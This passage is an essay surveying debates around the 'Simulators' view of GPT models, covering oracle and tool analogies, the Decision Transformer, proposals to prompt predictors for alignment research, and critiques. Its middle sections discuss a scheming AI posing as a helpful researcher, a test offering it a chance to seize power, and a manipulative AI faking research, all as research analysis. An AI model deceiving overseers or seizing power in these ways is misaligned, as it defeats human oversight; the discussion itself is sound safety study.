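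For base models, the result is even weaker evidence about the actor. Nobody had much reason to think that a text predictor would dislike abuse. If the actor exists, it might like predictable text, but Murphy and Megan only proposed a test of that and did not run it. They imagined a training set in which an ordinary word is nearly always followed by varied English sentences, but very occasionally by a strange symbol and an endless row of the letter *a*. A model that chose the symbol more often than it appeared after that word in training would be steering toward predictable text. They expected GPT-3 to pass the test.

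GPT-3 did sometimes fall into very predictable text, like the endless row of opening parentheses in the AI Dungeon session. An actor looking for easy text might do this, but a plain predictor could also get stuck this way. Each repetition makes another more likely, and GPT never continues its own text in training, so it doesn't learn to get out of a loop. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by checking the probability GPT gives to the first repetition. An actor looking for easy text should make that probability too high, while a plain predictor should roughly match the probability in real text.

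Base models also sometimes gave the answers a power-seeking agent would give, and larger ones did so more often. This too is weak evidence of agency, because people and fictional robots express a desire for power throughout the training text, and a network with no desires would reproduce it. Stronger evidence would be unrelated prompts converging on the same preference, as stories once converged on wedding parties.

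Later work has mostly strengthened the case for many characters in one network. Kang and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-trained models supports it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that characters correspond to stable regions in a space of measurable patterns of activity inside the network, and concludes that many experiments have supported the idea that models adopt roles. But an actor would also need a repertoire of characters, so these findings are not evidence against an actor.

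*The persona selection model* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, contrasts two pictures of a language model. In one, the network is a "masked shoggoth", named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and plays the assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. In the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant as a simulated person and has no goal except to simulate that person accurately. The researchers use the idea of simulated characters in their own work but are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

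Text can also move towards a goal without any actor behind it. Dumas, responding to Anthropic's post, recalls Janus's stories from base models in which a character produces a magic book and declares that whatever is written there will shape the story. The character writes in the book, the words become part of the prompt, and the story follows them. These are anecdotes, and a person may have picked the branches. But they give a tester reason to check whether a story that keeps heading for the same ending is following a character's wishes.

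## Is GPT an oracle, a tool, a genie or a copy of people?

Researchers mostly tested GPT-3 as though it were an oracle, a machine that only answers questions. The comparison is natural because GPT-3 did nothing until somebody sent it text, replied with more text, and usually kept no memory of the exchange. *Simulators* concedes that, leaving aside the content of the replies, this behavior perfectly matches Bostrom's description of an oracle.

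Janus objects that training rewards GPT for realistic text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 80% of the pages answering a medical question repeat a popular myth and 20% give the correct answer. A good predictor gives the myth a probability of 80%, so a program that always picks the most probable answer would repeat the myth every time.

Janus agrees that a suitable prompt can get GPT to act as an oracle, and GPT-3 can be one if the word just means a system that people use to answer questions. The difference between GPT and an oracle matters more for deciding which risks to worry about. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. That fear is reasonable for a machine that benefits from a good record over many questions, but GPT's training offers no such benefit, for the same reason that it doesn't reward duller text.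 A more ordinary danger with GPT is that it gives the answer people usually give.

### Food at the end of the maze

If GPT isn't trying to be right, a list of questions may be a poor test of what it can do. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2, was unimpressed by the GPT-3 paper as soon as it came out, partly because of its tests. Nostalgebraist compared them to finding a superintelligent alien and reporting only that it has an IQ of about 100 when it is blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess.

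A later essay signed "nost", *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), illustrates the problem with a mouse in a maze. An experimenter puts food at the end to find out whether the mouse can solve the maze. A prompt gives GPT no comparable incentive, because its training rewards it for making the mistakes that the writer of the text it is continuing would make.

Failing to recognise the task a prompt is meant to set can make a model look worse at that task than it is, and can exaggerate the difference between two models. If a small model recognises the intended task 40% of the time and a large one 90% of the time, and both do it correctly 90% of the time when they recognise it, they will score 36% and 81%. The large model seems more than twice as good at the task, although it is only better at recognising which task was intended.

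Nostalgebraist wanted testers to give the model a direct signal about what they wanted, and called this "ecological evaluation". Testers could fine-tune the model on the task, or leave its weights alone and train a small extra network to read its output. Fine-tuning might teach the model something new, which would spoil the test. Nostalgebraist argued that adjusting only the bias terms, a small part of the network, gives the same benefits and mostly makes existing patterns more or less prominent.

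The essay's main example is BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. After ordinary fine-tuning, it did about as well on most of the GPT-3 paper's tasks as GPT-3 did with a few-shot prompt. BERT often had more examples to learn from, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, either GPT-3 could do much more than its scores suggested, or most of its extra size had added very little. Nostalgebraist first wrote that no one knew which, then withdrew the claim in November 2021. Another team had already made GPT models match BERTs of similar size by training part of the input instead of writing prompts by hand. Nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

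*Simulators* uses this argument to warn that people underestimate GPT, and credits nostalgebraist with the view that no ecological evaluation of such models exists. That overstates the 2021 essay, which says plenty of people were doing such evaluations, mostly with small models. Nostalgebraist also drew a more modest conclusion, expecting that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That forecast now looks wrong, but the objection to the tests doesn't depend on it.

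Janus allows one exception, the log loss on text the model hasn't seen. Training optimizes the model for this measure, but a loss in nats doesn't show whether the model can do chemistry.

### Asking for an inquiry instead of an answer

Thinking of GPT as an oracle also affects how people use it. Each token GPT produces becomes part of its next prompt, so every answer can lead to another question. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can't do this, because it takes photographs as input but produces only labels.

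The short-answer tests in the GPT-3 paper made little use of this. But according to *Simulators*, OpenAI found that most of its customers used the API to write free-form text.

Janus applies the point to a plan to have a future GPT write the solution to the alignment problem as it would appear 2,000 years from now. Even if an all-knowing GPT would write something useful, a limited one might not. A finished article usually gives its result near the beginning, so GPT would have to write the result before doing any of the work.

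A better prompt might begin an inquiry. If a car won't start, the prompt could be a mechanic's notes, where each check leads to the next, instead of a repair report that opens by naming the fault. Janus describes the general problem as finding a question that leads GPT to a better question, and eventually to the answer. The worked steps that raised GPT-3's scores are good evidence that this works on short problems, but much weaker evidence that long enough notes would solve a problem nobody has solved.

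Charlie Steiner, a commenter on *Simulators*, had earlier called such a model an "intuitive Oracle". If someone trains GPT-3 on medical textbooks and asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, he wrote, "it will tell you what humans have said about curing Alzheimer's". He thought it lacked search, a way to go through many possible cures and find one that works.

Janus called this an excellent description of the difficulty but thought GPT could overcome it in principle. Janus argued that GPT probably did some searching internally already, and that a stronger model might learn better concepts than people have, which would leave it only a short step from a cure for Alzheimer's. Steiner replied that something in the simulation would still have to find the cure. He thought it was safe to simulate a person who writes a diary, but not safe by default to simulate a reasoner who quickly cures Alzheimer's,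 because no human reasons that well. If he is right, the prompts that make GPT a better oracle may do so by creating a more capable agent.

### The tool and the genie

Karnofsky's tool works out which action would be best and displays the result, and a person decides what to do with it. A base model fits the second half of this description very well. *Objection 2* gives the example of IBM's quiz program Watson, which acted as an agent on the television show *Jeopardy!* but could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each. GPT-3's network produces a similar list of tokens, with a probability for each. A person can read the list, as Loom's users sometimes did, or let a sampling program act on it.

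*Simulators* rejects the label "tool" for GPT because it takes a tool to be a system optimised for one specific task. But Karnofsky didn't require a tool to be specialised, so GPT's versatility is no reason to exclude it. He was recommending a general-purpose tool, and hoped it could even help people work out how to make AI safe. LessWrong's short reference page *Tool AI* likewise defines a tool by its builders' purpose and its lack of goal-seeking, and adds that the term usually refers to general AI.

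The first half of Karnofsky's description fits GPT-3 less well. Google Maps scores a route by factors such as distance and traffic. GPT-3 scores the words "turn left" by how likely they are to come next, so it can score a wrong turning that many people recommend above the right one. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a program with a function that predicted the result of each action. According to a commenter on *Objection 2*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought this function made it too easy to gloss over details. GPT-3 resembles the function more than the whole tool, because it makes predictions but has no part that ranks actions by how well they would serve the user.

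Much of the dispute is still over words. Both sides can agree that OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, that people can use it for particular jobs, and that it does nothing until somebody runs it. Karnofsky's definition is based on how a system works when people use it, whereas Janus looks at what the training optimised. Someone who defends Karnofsky's definition can still call the base model a tool without disputing any fact in *Simulators*.

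The tool and simulator views differ on how far to trust the output. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no "want" of its own, so users have no reason to expect deliberate trickery in its output. On the simulator view, the network may have no wants and still produce the words of a character who has them. If the text so far introduces a swindler, a persuasive lie is a good prediction. Karnofsky also expected a tool to make its reasoning visible. GPT-3's probabilities show which words are likely but not why, and any explanation it writes is also predicted text.

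The genie, which carries out a command and then waits, is the weakest match for a base model, because a base model may respond to a command by writing more commands. Janus gives InstructGPT (OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3) and Codex as examples of GPT acting as a genie, and says that following instructions is only one of many patterns in human writing.

That is a fair description of the base model. It is less convincing for InstructGPT, because OpenAI trained that model to follow instructions. Janus's test is what the training optimised, and by that test InstructGPT could reasonably be called a genie. The main thing it lacked was the ability to act, since it could draft a letter but not send it.

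### A copy of many writers

A machine-learning researcher might prefer to say that GPT copies the people who wrote its training text, which is known as behaviour cloning. *Simulators* quotes a 1995 definition of this as reconstructing a skill from an operator's "behavioural traces". The traces might be a pilot's movements of the controls. For GPT they are web pages and books, and the term is accurate because GPT is trained to predict them. Janus accepts the term but says that GPT clones the behaviour of a universe rather than that of a single demonstrator.

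Most prompts describe situations that nobody has written about, so the term "copy" doesn't fit GPT well, even if it is extended to mean that GPT contains many copies and the prompt chooses one. For example, the training text may not include a beekeeper who lives in a lighthouse and gets a parking fine, in which case there is no one to copy. GPT-3 can still continue the story because it has learned how beekeepers talk, what a lighthouse is like and how people react to fines.

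Such combinations are very common in language. With 1,000 occupations, 1,000 places and 1,000 misfortunes, a writer can begin a billion different stories. A network can learn about each of these 3,000 parts from texts where it appears with different ones. Janus argues that training on language encourages a network to learn how the parts combine, because this helps it predict new sentences.

The prompt also grows with every token GPT generates. If the prompt determines which person GPT copies, that person changes slightly after each token, and the text generated in imitation of one person helps determine the next. Janus therefore finds it unwieldy to think of GPT as a fixed set of copies.

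A defender could answer that ordinary behaviour cloning also has to cope with new situations, since a network that copies a pilot will meet winds that the pilot never flew in. The definition also doesn't require a single operator. So this argument is mainly about what the word "copy" suggests, and it matters mostly because the word also suggests a limit on ability.

### The Decision Transformer and its correction

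Janus thinks that a predictor can do better than the people it learned from. This would distinguish it from a copy, since a copy of a chess player should play no better than the player. Janus's "supreme counterexample" to the supposed limit on predictors is the Decision Transformer, which, according to *Simulators*, achieved the best results in its field despite being trained on random behaviour.

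*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a network with GPT's design to predict actions instead of words, using recordings of agents playing video games or controlling simulated robots. Before each action, the recording gives the situation and the total reward the agent went on to earn. To use the trained network, a person enters a high target reward, and the network predicts what an agent about to earn that much would do. After each action, a program subtracts the reward just earned from the target. The target works rather like the heading "award-winning short story" in Sabeti's prompts.

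This can do far better than copying everyone. One set of recordings shows agents improving from beginners to a middling standard. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Simulated robot | Copying all the recordings | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4.3 | 36.6 |
| Hopper | 27.6 | 82.7 |
| Walker | 36.9 | 66.6 |

But the network may have just been copying the better recordings. Chen and colleagues checked this by training other networks on only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. In most cases, the Decision Transformer was about as good as the best of these networks. They concluded that it can focus on a particular part of its data. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the Decision Transformer outperforms the best demonstrator.

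The random data appear only in a small illustration. Chen and colleagues trained a network on random walks around a diagram of connected points, and it then found the shortest routes. Random walks are quite good training data for this task. If the shortest route takes three steps and every point has two exits, one walk in eight follows it. For a route of 100 steps, the chance is about one in 10³⁰. A robot that has to run needs a long series of well-chosen movements, and random movements will almost never include one.

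In the comments on *Simulators*, a researcher who had tried the method on random robot data corrected Janus. With random data, the Decision Transformer reached only 4% of its performance with "medium-expert" data, half of which came from an expert. The figure appears to come from *RvS* (2021), a study of such methods by Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, the medium-expert scores for the three robots in the table average about 101, so 4% would be roughly four points above random movement. The best of the random recordings might well have scored that much.

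The researcher also rejected Janus's claim that GPT-like models had the best results in games. In the paper Janus cited, a reinforcement-learning method trained on one Atari game at a time had beaten a Decision Transformer trained on many games. Janus thanked the researcher and promised to correct the essay, but the sentence about random behaviour was still there after 2022.

The Decision Transformer has trouble combining the good parts of poor recordings. In a small example, two recorded walkers go from home to a shop by way of a bridge. The first takes two steps to the bridge, then wanders for eight more before reaching the shop. The second takes seven steps to the bridge and two more to the shop. Joining the better half of each trip gives a four-step route. If someone asks the Decision Transformer for a ten-step trip from home, it has eight steps left at the bridge, which matches the first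 walker's wandering. If they ask for a four-step trip, no recorded trip from home matches the request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls difficulty with this kind of joining, known as "trajectory stitching", the method's central limitation.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues that luck causes another problem. If a safe choice always scores 5, and a gamble scores 10 once in ten tries and 0 otherwise, everyone who scored 10 had gambled. A network asked for 10 will therefore gamble too, and score 1 on average.

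The correction removes Janus's best evidence, but it doesn't prove that a predictor can never exceed its demonstrators. Janus's underlying claim was that the limit depends on everything that can be learned from the recordings together about how the world works, and Janus admits in the essay that this information may be hard to extract. Emmons and colleagues found that methods which estimate the long-term value of actions did comparatively well on the random robot data, so those recordings evidently contained useful information that the Decision Transformer did not extract.

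Emmons and colleagues also got competitive results from random data on a different set of tasks, using a simpler network and specifying a goal to reach instead of a reward. Specifying a goal makes random behaviour more useful for training, because a robot arm that misses the door still provides an example of how to reach the place where it ended up.

For text, a perfect predictor trained only on the writer who is right 70% of the time is a better example than the Decision Transformer. Always picking the predictor's most probable answer removes the writer's occasional mistakes, so the predictor can do better than the writer. This wouldn't help with the medical myth, because most of the writers make the same mistake.

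## Who took up the idea in 2022, and for what

Janus posted *Simulators* on 2 September 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. By early 2026 it had 718 points from readers' votes, while six related posts from the same summer had between 18 and 60.

The forum's moderators soon featured the essay. The moderator who announced this felt less confused about language models after reading it, and singled out the prediction orthogonality thesis and the discussion of how characters can be agents when the network isn't. The moderator also liked that the arguments were based on technical details of how GPT is trained, and that the essay was bold in trying to name something so messy.

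Other readers felt that *Simulators* put into words what they already believed. One called it a synthesis of ideas that had never been at the front of their mind. Another was underwhelmed at first, because it seemed obvious to anyone who had worked with GPT, but later came to value it. This reader had often met people who treated GPT as an agent trying to maximize something. That had sounded wrong, but the reader had no clear idea why before *Simulators*.

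These comments are good evidence that people needed the vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that it describes the network correctly, since a wrong explanation can also make people feel less confused.

### Asking a predictor for safety research

The most ambitious use researchers considered was alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Several had begun writing about this before *Simulators* came out. They hoped to describe a document so that its most likely continuation would be useful research, then have a very capable successor to GPT-3 continue it. They called this conditioning, because the model predicts what follows, given the description.

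The people who wrote similar posts that summer knew each other's work and did not reach the same conclusion separately. Arun Jose, who posts as Jozdien, credits Janus with the strategy in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022). Johannes Treutlein's *Training goals for large language models* (2022) credits its main idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who wrote the prompt-programming paper. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, mentored Jose and Treutlein, and he and Treutlein commented on drafts of *Simulators*.

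Jose uses the example of paperclips to explain the idea's appeal. A predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, so if someone asks it for a lot of paperclips, it describes a person buying a lot of paperclips from a shop. A machine that ranked outcomes by the number of paperclips might do something much worse.

Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) contains the boldest proposal. It works like this:

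1. The prompt describes a world that bans research on more powerful machine learning in the year 2000, restricts chips with more than 10,000 transistors, and spends 2% of its income on alignment.
2. It adds that these arrangements last for 2,000 years.
3. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook on how to align superhuman AI, with proofs. Over the next century, other researchers and proof-checking machines confirm that it is correct.
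4. The prompt ends with "The contents of the textbook are:" and the model continues.
5. The user repeats this with slightly different histories, compares the textbooks, and checks the proofs on real machines.

Jermyn assumed that the model could accurately predict whatever the prompt described, and he acknowledged that a lot depended on this. One commenter called the idea of a model simulating entire worlds "Sci-Fi, even by LessWrong standards", and pointed out that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. A model might likewise write a future textbook without simulating the 2,000 years before it. But the textbook would still need to contain discoveries that nobody has made, and a model that didn't simulate the researchers would need another way to produce them.

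Jermyn also considered interviewing a character called Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher". If Alice does well on a set of test problems, she might be a real expert who wants to help, an overconfident person who got lucky, or a scheming AI that is pretending to help. Adding to the prompt that she has proved 132 theorems makes the overconfident person less likely. To expose the schemer, Jermyn suggested describing a world that offers an AI an easy chance to seize power, and seeing whether Alice takes it. He admitted that a patient schemer could pass this test and pursue her goals slowly, for example by nudging human culture towards them over a million years.

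### The wrong kind of author

These proposals have a problem, because people already write texts presented as if they came from the future. A commenter on Treutlein's post found a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future" with a single search. A model trained on such pages and prompted for a "textbook from the year 4000" would most likely imitate one that somebody made up recently. Treutlein agreed that a prompt alone probably wouldn't make the model predict a real future text. Jermyn suggested training a model to predict, say, tomorrow's newspaper from today's, so that it would learn to treat dates as real.

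Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) collected the proposals in *Conditioning Predictive Models* and tried a few prompts on versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When they supplied the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated a reply that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group), the model generated an introduction that promised a full solution and outlined what the report would cover, but the printed passage doesn't contain a solution. The new heading changed what the document claimed, as "award-winning" had changed Sabeti's stories, but a model that can't solve the problem can still generate a confident introduction.

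They also asked a model whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, which suggests that it treated texts from the future as fiction. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it did not treat snow in New York in July as suspicious, so the researchers drew only a weak conclusion.

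They worried most about a failure that would affect a much better predictor. An exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. In the same way, if a prompt calls for alignment research far better than people are likely to produce, a good predictor may infer that an AI wrote the research. If that AI is more likely than not to be hostile, the predictor will write what a hostile AI would want people to read. This would be a problem even if the predictor weren't superintelligent, just as a human researcher doing their best to imitate a scheming superintelligence would be a bad person to take advice from.

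James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, worked out how quickly the suspicion grows. They imagine that the predictor gives some small probability to a manipulative AI already secretly running the world that the prompt describes. Such an AI might fake a thousand years of research because it expects people in other worlds to predict its world and copy the results. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that it can guess what the prompt will ask for and will almost certainly arrange it. If the events in the prompt have a probability of *x* in a world without such an AI, Bayes' rule gives

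$$\text{new odds of a manipulative AI} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1}{x}$$

With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the results look like this:

| Probability of the described events without a manipulative AI | New odds | Chance that a manipulative AI is behind the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

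By this measure, Jermyn's textbook prompt is terrible, because a worldwide ban that lasts 2,000 years is extremely unlikely. Lucassen and Hubinger recommend describing the broadest set of events that would still lead to good research, and asking for ten years of history instead of a thousand.

Jermyn replied that the calculation depends on the AI guessing the prompt. If users chose at random among ten good prompts, it could guess correctly only a tenth of the time. Lucassen answered with a smaller example, in which four helpful events each have a probability of 1/8 and no two can happen together. If a user picks one at random, the AI guesses it with a probability of 1/4, so the odds of manipulation double. But the user could also write that one of the four happens, without saying which. That has a probability of 1/2, so the odds again double. Picking at random was therefore no better than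 asking for something vaguer. Jermyn accepted this, though Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on the idea.

All these numbers depend on an unobserved AI and a predictor that nobody had built. The general point, which needs fewer assumptions, is that people prompt for unusual documents because the usual ones aren't good enough, and the more unusual a document is, the less certain it is who wrote it.

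Hubinger and colleagues noticed that predicting future research is safe if dangerous AI is unlikely to exist in the future, but that people need the help less in that case. They considered prompts in which a disaster destroys the factories that make computer chips, which would give human researchers more time, and asking only for work that people could plausibly do. Despite these problems, they thought conditioning was the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of language models.

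### Conjecture's alternative: keep a person in the loop

Janus and their colleagues at Conjecture had a less ambitious plan. A researcher would work continuously with a base model, reading its suggestions, discarding most of them and steering the rest, so no single prompt had to produce a finished solution. Connor Leahy, who ran the company, named this "cyborgism". Janus described it in the comments on *Simulators* in 2022, and the post *Cyborgism* set it out in full in 2023.

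The plan grew out of a worry about OpenAI's alternative. OpenAI wanted to hand more and more alignment research to AI assistants, with people mostly supervising. An assistant that works alone has to keep to a goal, remember what it is doing and recover from mistakes, and a dangerous agent needs the same abilities. *Cyborgism* argues that oracles and genies need most of them too, so building a better question-answering machine also brings dangerous agents closer. People already have these abilities, so they could supply the goals and judgement while GPT supplied knowledge and many ideas.

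Some of GPT's faults become useful when a researcher uses it to look for ideas. A company selling a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers, but a researcher can throw those away. If one suggestion in 50 is good and rejecting a bad one takes ten seconds, the researcher finds a good one about every eight minutes. GPT also doesn't carry over yesterday's approach when given a new prompt. Conjecture wanted to build more tools like Loom and train alignment researchers to use them. It preferred base models, partly because Janus expected training on human ratings to narrow what a model could write.

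One commenter suspected that GPT would speed up some research more than others. If it made research ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twice as fast in directions that lead to a solution, researchers pursuing the dead ends would seem far more productive, and others might join them. Janus agreed that the concern was valid, but said that it applies to any research method and that people would have to stop being impressed by how quickly somebody writes. That is a fair reply, though a tool that produces fluent text on any subject probably makes the problem worse.

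Another commenter objected that the person would limit how fast the work could go. If a researcher still has to do a fifth of the work unaided, the whole job can never go more than five times as fast, however good the model becomes. Janus accepted some loss of speed in return for safety, and expected full automation to be less useful in the short term anyway. The main evidence that the method worked was Janus's own account of using it.

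### Simulated people in academic papers

Meanwhile, academic researchers were using GPT-3 to imitate people, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Two of their papers came out in August 2022, before *Simulators*, so their language didn't come from it.

In *Social Simulacra* (2022), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used GPT-3 to help designers see what might go wrong in an online community before anyone joins. A designer describes the community's purpose, its rules and a few members. GPT-3 then invents many more members and writes their posts, including rude ones. People shown real Reddit conversations beside generated ones misidentified which were real 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The system also has a "Multiverse" function that produces other versions of a conversation, much like Loom. Park's team used the word "simulacra" for the imitation community and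 made no claim about whether the network has goals.

Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2022) had GPT-3 play the subjects of well-known experiments, varying details such as the subjects' names. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter orders the subject to give another person what seem to be increasingly severe electric shocks. Of 100 simulated subjects, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. Because Milgram's study is famous, GPT-3 could have been repeating what it had read, so the team also invented new scenarios. They explicitly contrasted their approach with treating a language model as having behaviour of its own. Their contrast is close to Janus's distinction, but they used it to interpret experiments rather than to build a theory.

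In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Lisa Argyle and colleagues tried something similar with opinion surveys. They turned the details of real American survey respondents into short first-person descriptions and had GPT-3 complete each one with a vote. For the 2016 election, GPT-3's average probability of a vote for Donald Trump was 43%, compared with the 48% of respondents who had voted for him. The descriptions included each person's political party, which makes the vote fairly easy to guess. Argyle and her colleagues also argued that GPT-3 reflects the views of many groups rather than having one overall bias, and that the description determines which group's views appear.

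Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, took the idea furthest in *Language Models as Agent Models* (December 2022). He argued that a model trained on text by many writers can infer what a particular writer believes and wants, and can use this to predict the next words. Much of his evidence came from older experiments. In one from 2017, OpenAI trained a network to predict Amazon product reviews one character at a time, and found that a single number inside it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. That number alone could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and setting it by hand made the network write happier or angrier reviews. This is good evidence that prediction can teach a network something about writers. But a reviewer's mood is usually obvious from the words, and modelling somebody's plans is much harder.

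GPT-3 imitated groups of people reasonably well on the survey and obedience tasks. As with the guard and Mara, these results don't show whether the network has a goal of its own.

### How the idea spread after 2022

By January 2023, ten people, including Janus, had written up the first part of an online seminar about *Simulators*. That month Scott Alexander explained the essay to the much larger readership of Astral Codex Ten. He made a stronger claim than Janus had, writing that "GPT can only simulate", and described ChatGPT as GPT playing a helpful assistant. He wasn't sure that the idea gave alignment researchers anything they couldn't get from thinking about agents directly. He ended by suggesting that people might be similar, with brains that predict the world and learn from childhood rewards and punishments to play a character called the self.

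The idea reached academic publications partly through the people who had started it. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, cited Janus and reproduced diagrams from *Cyborgism*. Janus had claimed only that a predictor can simulate agents of any kind. Bereska and Gavves proposed that a predictor optimized strongly enough will simulate the processes that produced its training text. They supported this with examples but reported no experiment that tests it.

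In November 2023 *Nature* published *Role play with large language models*, by Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind with McDonell and Reynolds. They recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can discuss what the character believes or wants without attributing those beliefs or wants to the network. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says "I've thought of an object" need not have chosen one, as a person normally would have. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with the answers it has already given.

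## What calling GPT a simulator does and does not assert

As the idea spread, people who agreed that GPT is a simulator often meant different things. Some held a behavioural reading, in which "simulator" describes how the text unfolds one token at a time, as if by learned rules. Others held a mechanistic reading, in which the network works by simulating whatever produced the text, such as a person thinking or a newsroom preparing an article. The mechanistic reading is a much stronger claim, and it drew most of the criticism.

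Weather forecasting has programs of both sorts. National weather services use programs that step through the physics, dividing the atmosphere into small cells and calculating how the air in each one affects its neighbours. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, instead learned from past records how the weather tends to change. In early 2024 a commenter on *Simulators* defended it by saying that GPT predicts text roughly as GraphCast predicts weather. The commenter wanted to call the weather services' programs "emulations" and keep "simulation" for GraphCast. Most people would call both of them simulations, which makes the two sorts easy to confuse.

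Janus mostly wrote about behaviour. They described "behavioral" simulations of people, which a network could learn from what people write, without copying a brain. But they also wrote that training pushes a network to work out the "physics" of its training text. One reader counted 47 uses of "physics" in the essay and thought only the first few made clear that the word was a metaphor.

### What would count against it?

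Joe Collman, who commented on the essay in late 2022, thought "a transformer trained to predict the next token" was already an accurate name for GPT. He considered what such training produces a separate question that people would have to investigate. Janus replied that a thing can belong to several categories at once, and that GPT-3 is an AI, a machine-learning model and a simulator. Janus said the simulator category lets people discuss what GPT-3 has in common with image generators or programs that count letter sequences.

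Collman accepted this, but he expected people to start reasoning as follows:

1. GPT is a simulator.
2. Simulators have a certain property.
3. Therefore GPT has that property.

When the property is having no goals, step 1 is true if "simulator" means any network trained to predict, and step 2 is fairly safe if it means a network that only simulates. The argument looks sound only because the word changes meaning between the steps. Collman would have allowed a weaker version, in which people find it useful to think of GPT as a simulator, suspect that it has the property, and then check.

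Collman also asked what the claim implied about how the network works. If it implied nothing about mechanism, he wrote, it "doesn't seem to get us very far". He also asked what would disqualify a model from being called a simulator. Janus had made an exception for models that aren't inner-aligned, but Collman doubted that anyone could clearly distinguish a flawed simulator from a system pretending to be one. Training may favour output that systematically misleads people without giving the model any intention to mislead them.

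Janus acknowledged elsewhere in the comments that "simulator" was inadequate. A reader called metasemi had suggested "speculator" instead, because simulators in computing have traditionally reproduced real systems faithfully, whereas GPT readily continues stories about things that never happened. A speculation can be realistic, fanciful or absurd. Janus agreed that "simulator" wrongly suggests "deterministic fidelity", but wanted a word that leaves the personality to the characters, and "speculator" sounds like somebody with a mind. Metasemi agreed, and Janus suggested "speculative simulations" as a compromise. Both words still imply something about how GPT works, since "simulator" suggests a detailed model of the world inside the network and "speculator" suggests a thinker.

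Charlie Steiner's objection about Alzheimer's disease also depends on which reading is used. He argued that a simulated reasoner who quickly found a cure would be neither human-like nor safe by default. If the model writes out pages of a researcher's reasoning before it reaches the cure, people can at least read that reasoning. If it names the cure at once, Steiner wrote, it would still be "simulating something" to get the answer, possibly a search that also turns up dangerous solutions. Since no such reasoner appears in the text in that case, this is a claim about the network.

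Before trusting a powerful optimizer, Steiner wanted to know how people had built it, test it on toy problems, inspect how it worked and have it ask people for feedback. He thought all of this would be hard with one that emerges inside a predictor. Janus had already conceded that getting hidden knowledge out of a model was a separate problem. Steiner was about evenly split on whether simulators made alignment harder or were just a new way of thinking about it that few people had worked on yet.

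### Missing blog posts and invented films

Around the end of 2022, Beth Barnes wrote *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* because she kept meeting people who seemed to imagine that a model could perfectly simulate the world. Some had suggested that, instead of using a model to help break into a computer, one could have it imitate that computer's terminal and read off the secrets. But the model has had no access to that computer. At best, it predicts how a page showing that terminal would continue if the page had appeared in its training text, and somebody could easily have made such a page up. The same goes for the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run.

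Barnes thought the simulator idea added little to the statement that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data. Her main example was a prompt containing the introduction and title of a blog post about language models, but not the post itself, followed by a question about what the post says on the history of the field. The model's answer was that the post mentions how rapidly the field has evolved over the past few decades. Barnes suspected that the model had learned to answer this way from web pages with missing text, perhaps because the text was inside an image.

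Someone who liked the simulator view had told Barnes that developers could never train a model to distinguish this case from one where the post is really there, because the model would be simulating a person who is browsing either way. Barnes disagreed, arguing that a network does something quite different when it copies a quotation from its prompt than when it invents one, so it should be possible to detect which it is doing. Her reply seems right, because the network may behave differently in the two cases even if the simulated reader behaves the same.

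*You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* (February 2023) gives a case where describing a model as a simulator and describing it as a next-token predictor seem to lead to different predictions. When prompted to review films that don't exist, under the names of famously truthful characters, a model wrote the reviews. On the simulator view, one might expect an honest character to admit to never having heard of the film. A next-token predictor should write the review, because the heading of a film review is nearly always followed by a review.

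A defender of the simulator view can reply that the model was simulating a page rather than a person. This reply preserves the behavioural reading and is consistent with the earlier evidence that prompts work as descriptions of documents. But it also makes the simulator view so similar to next-token prediction that Barnes could fairly ask what the word "simulator" adds.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than writing

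Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted on 8 April, that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. His first example was a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors.

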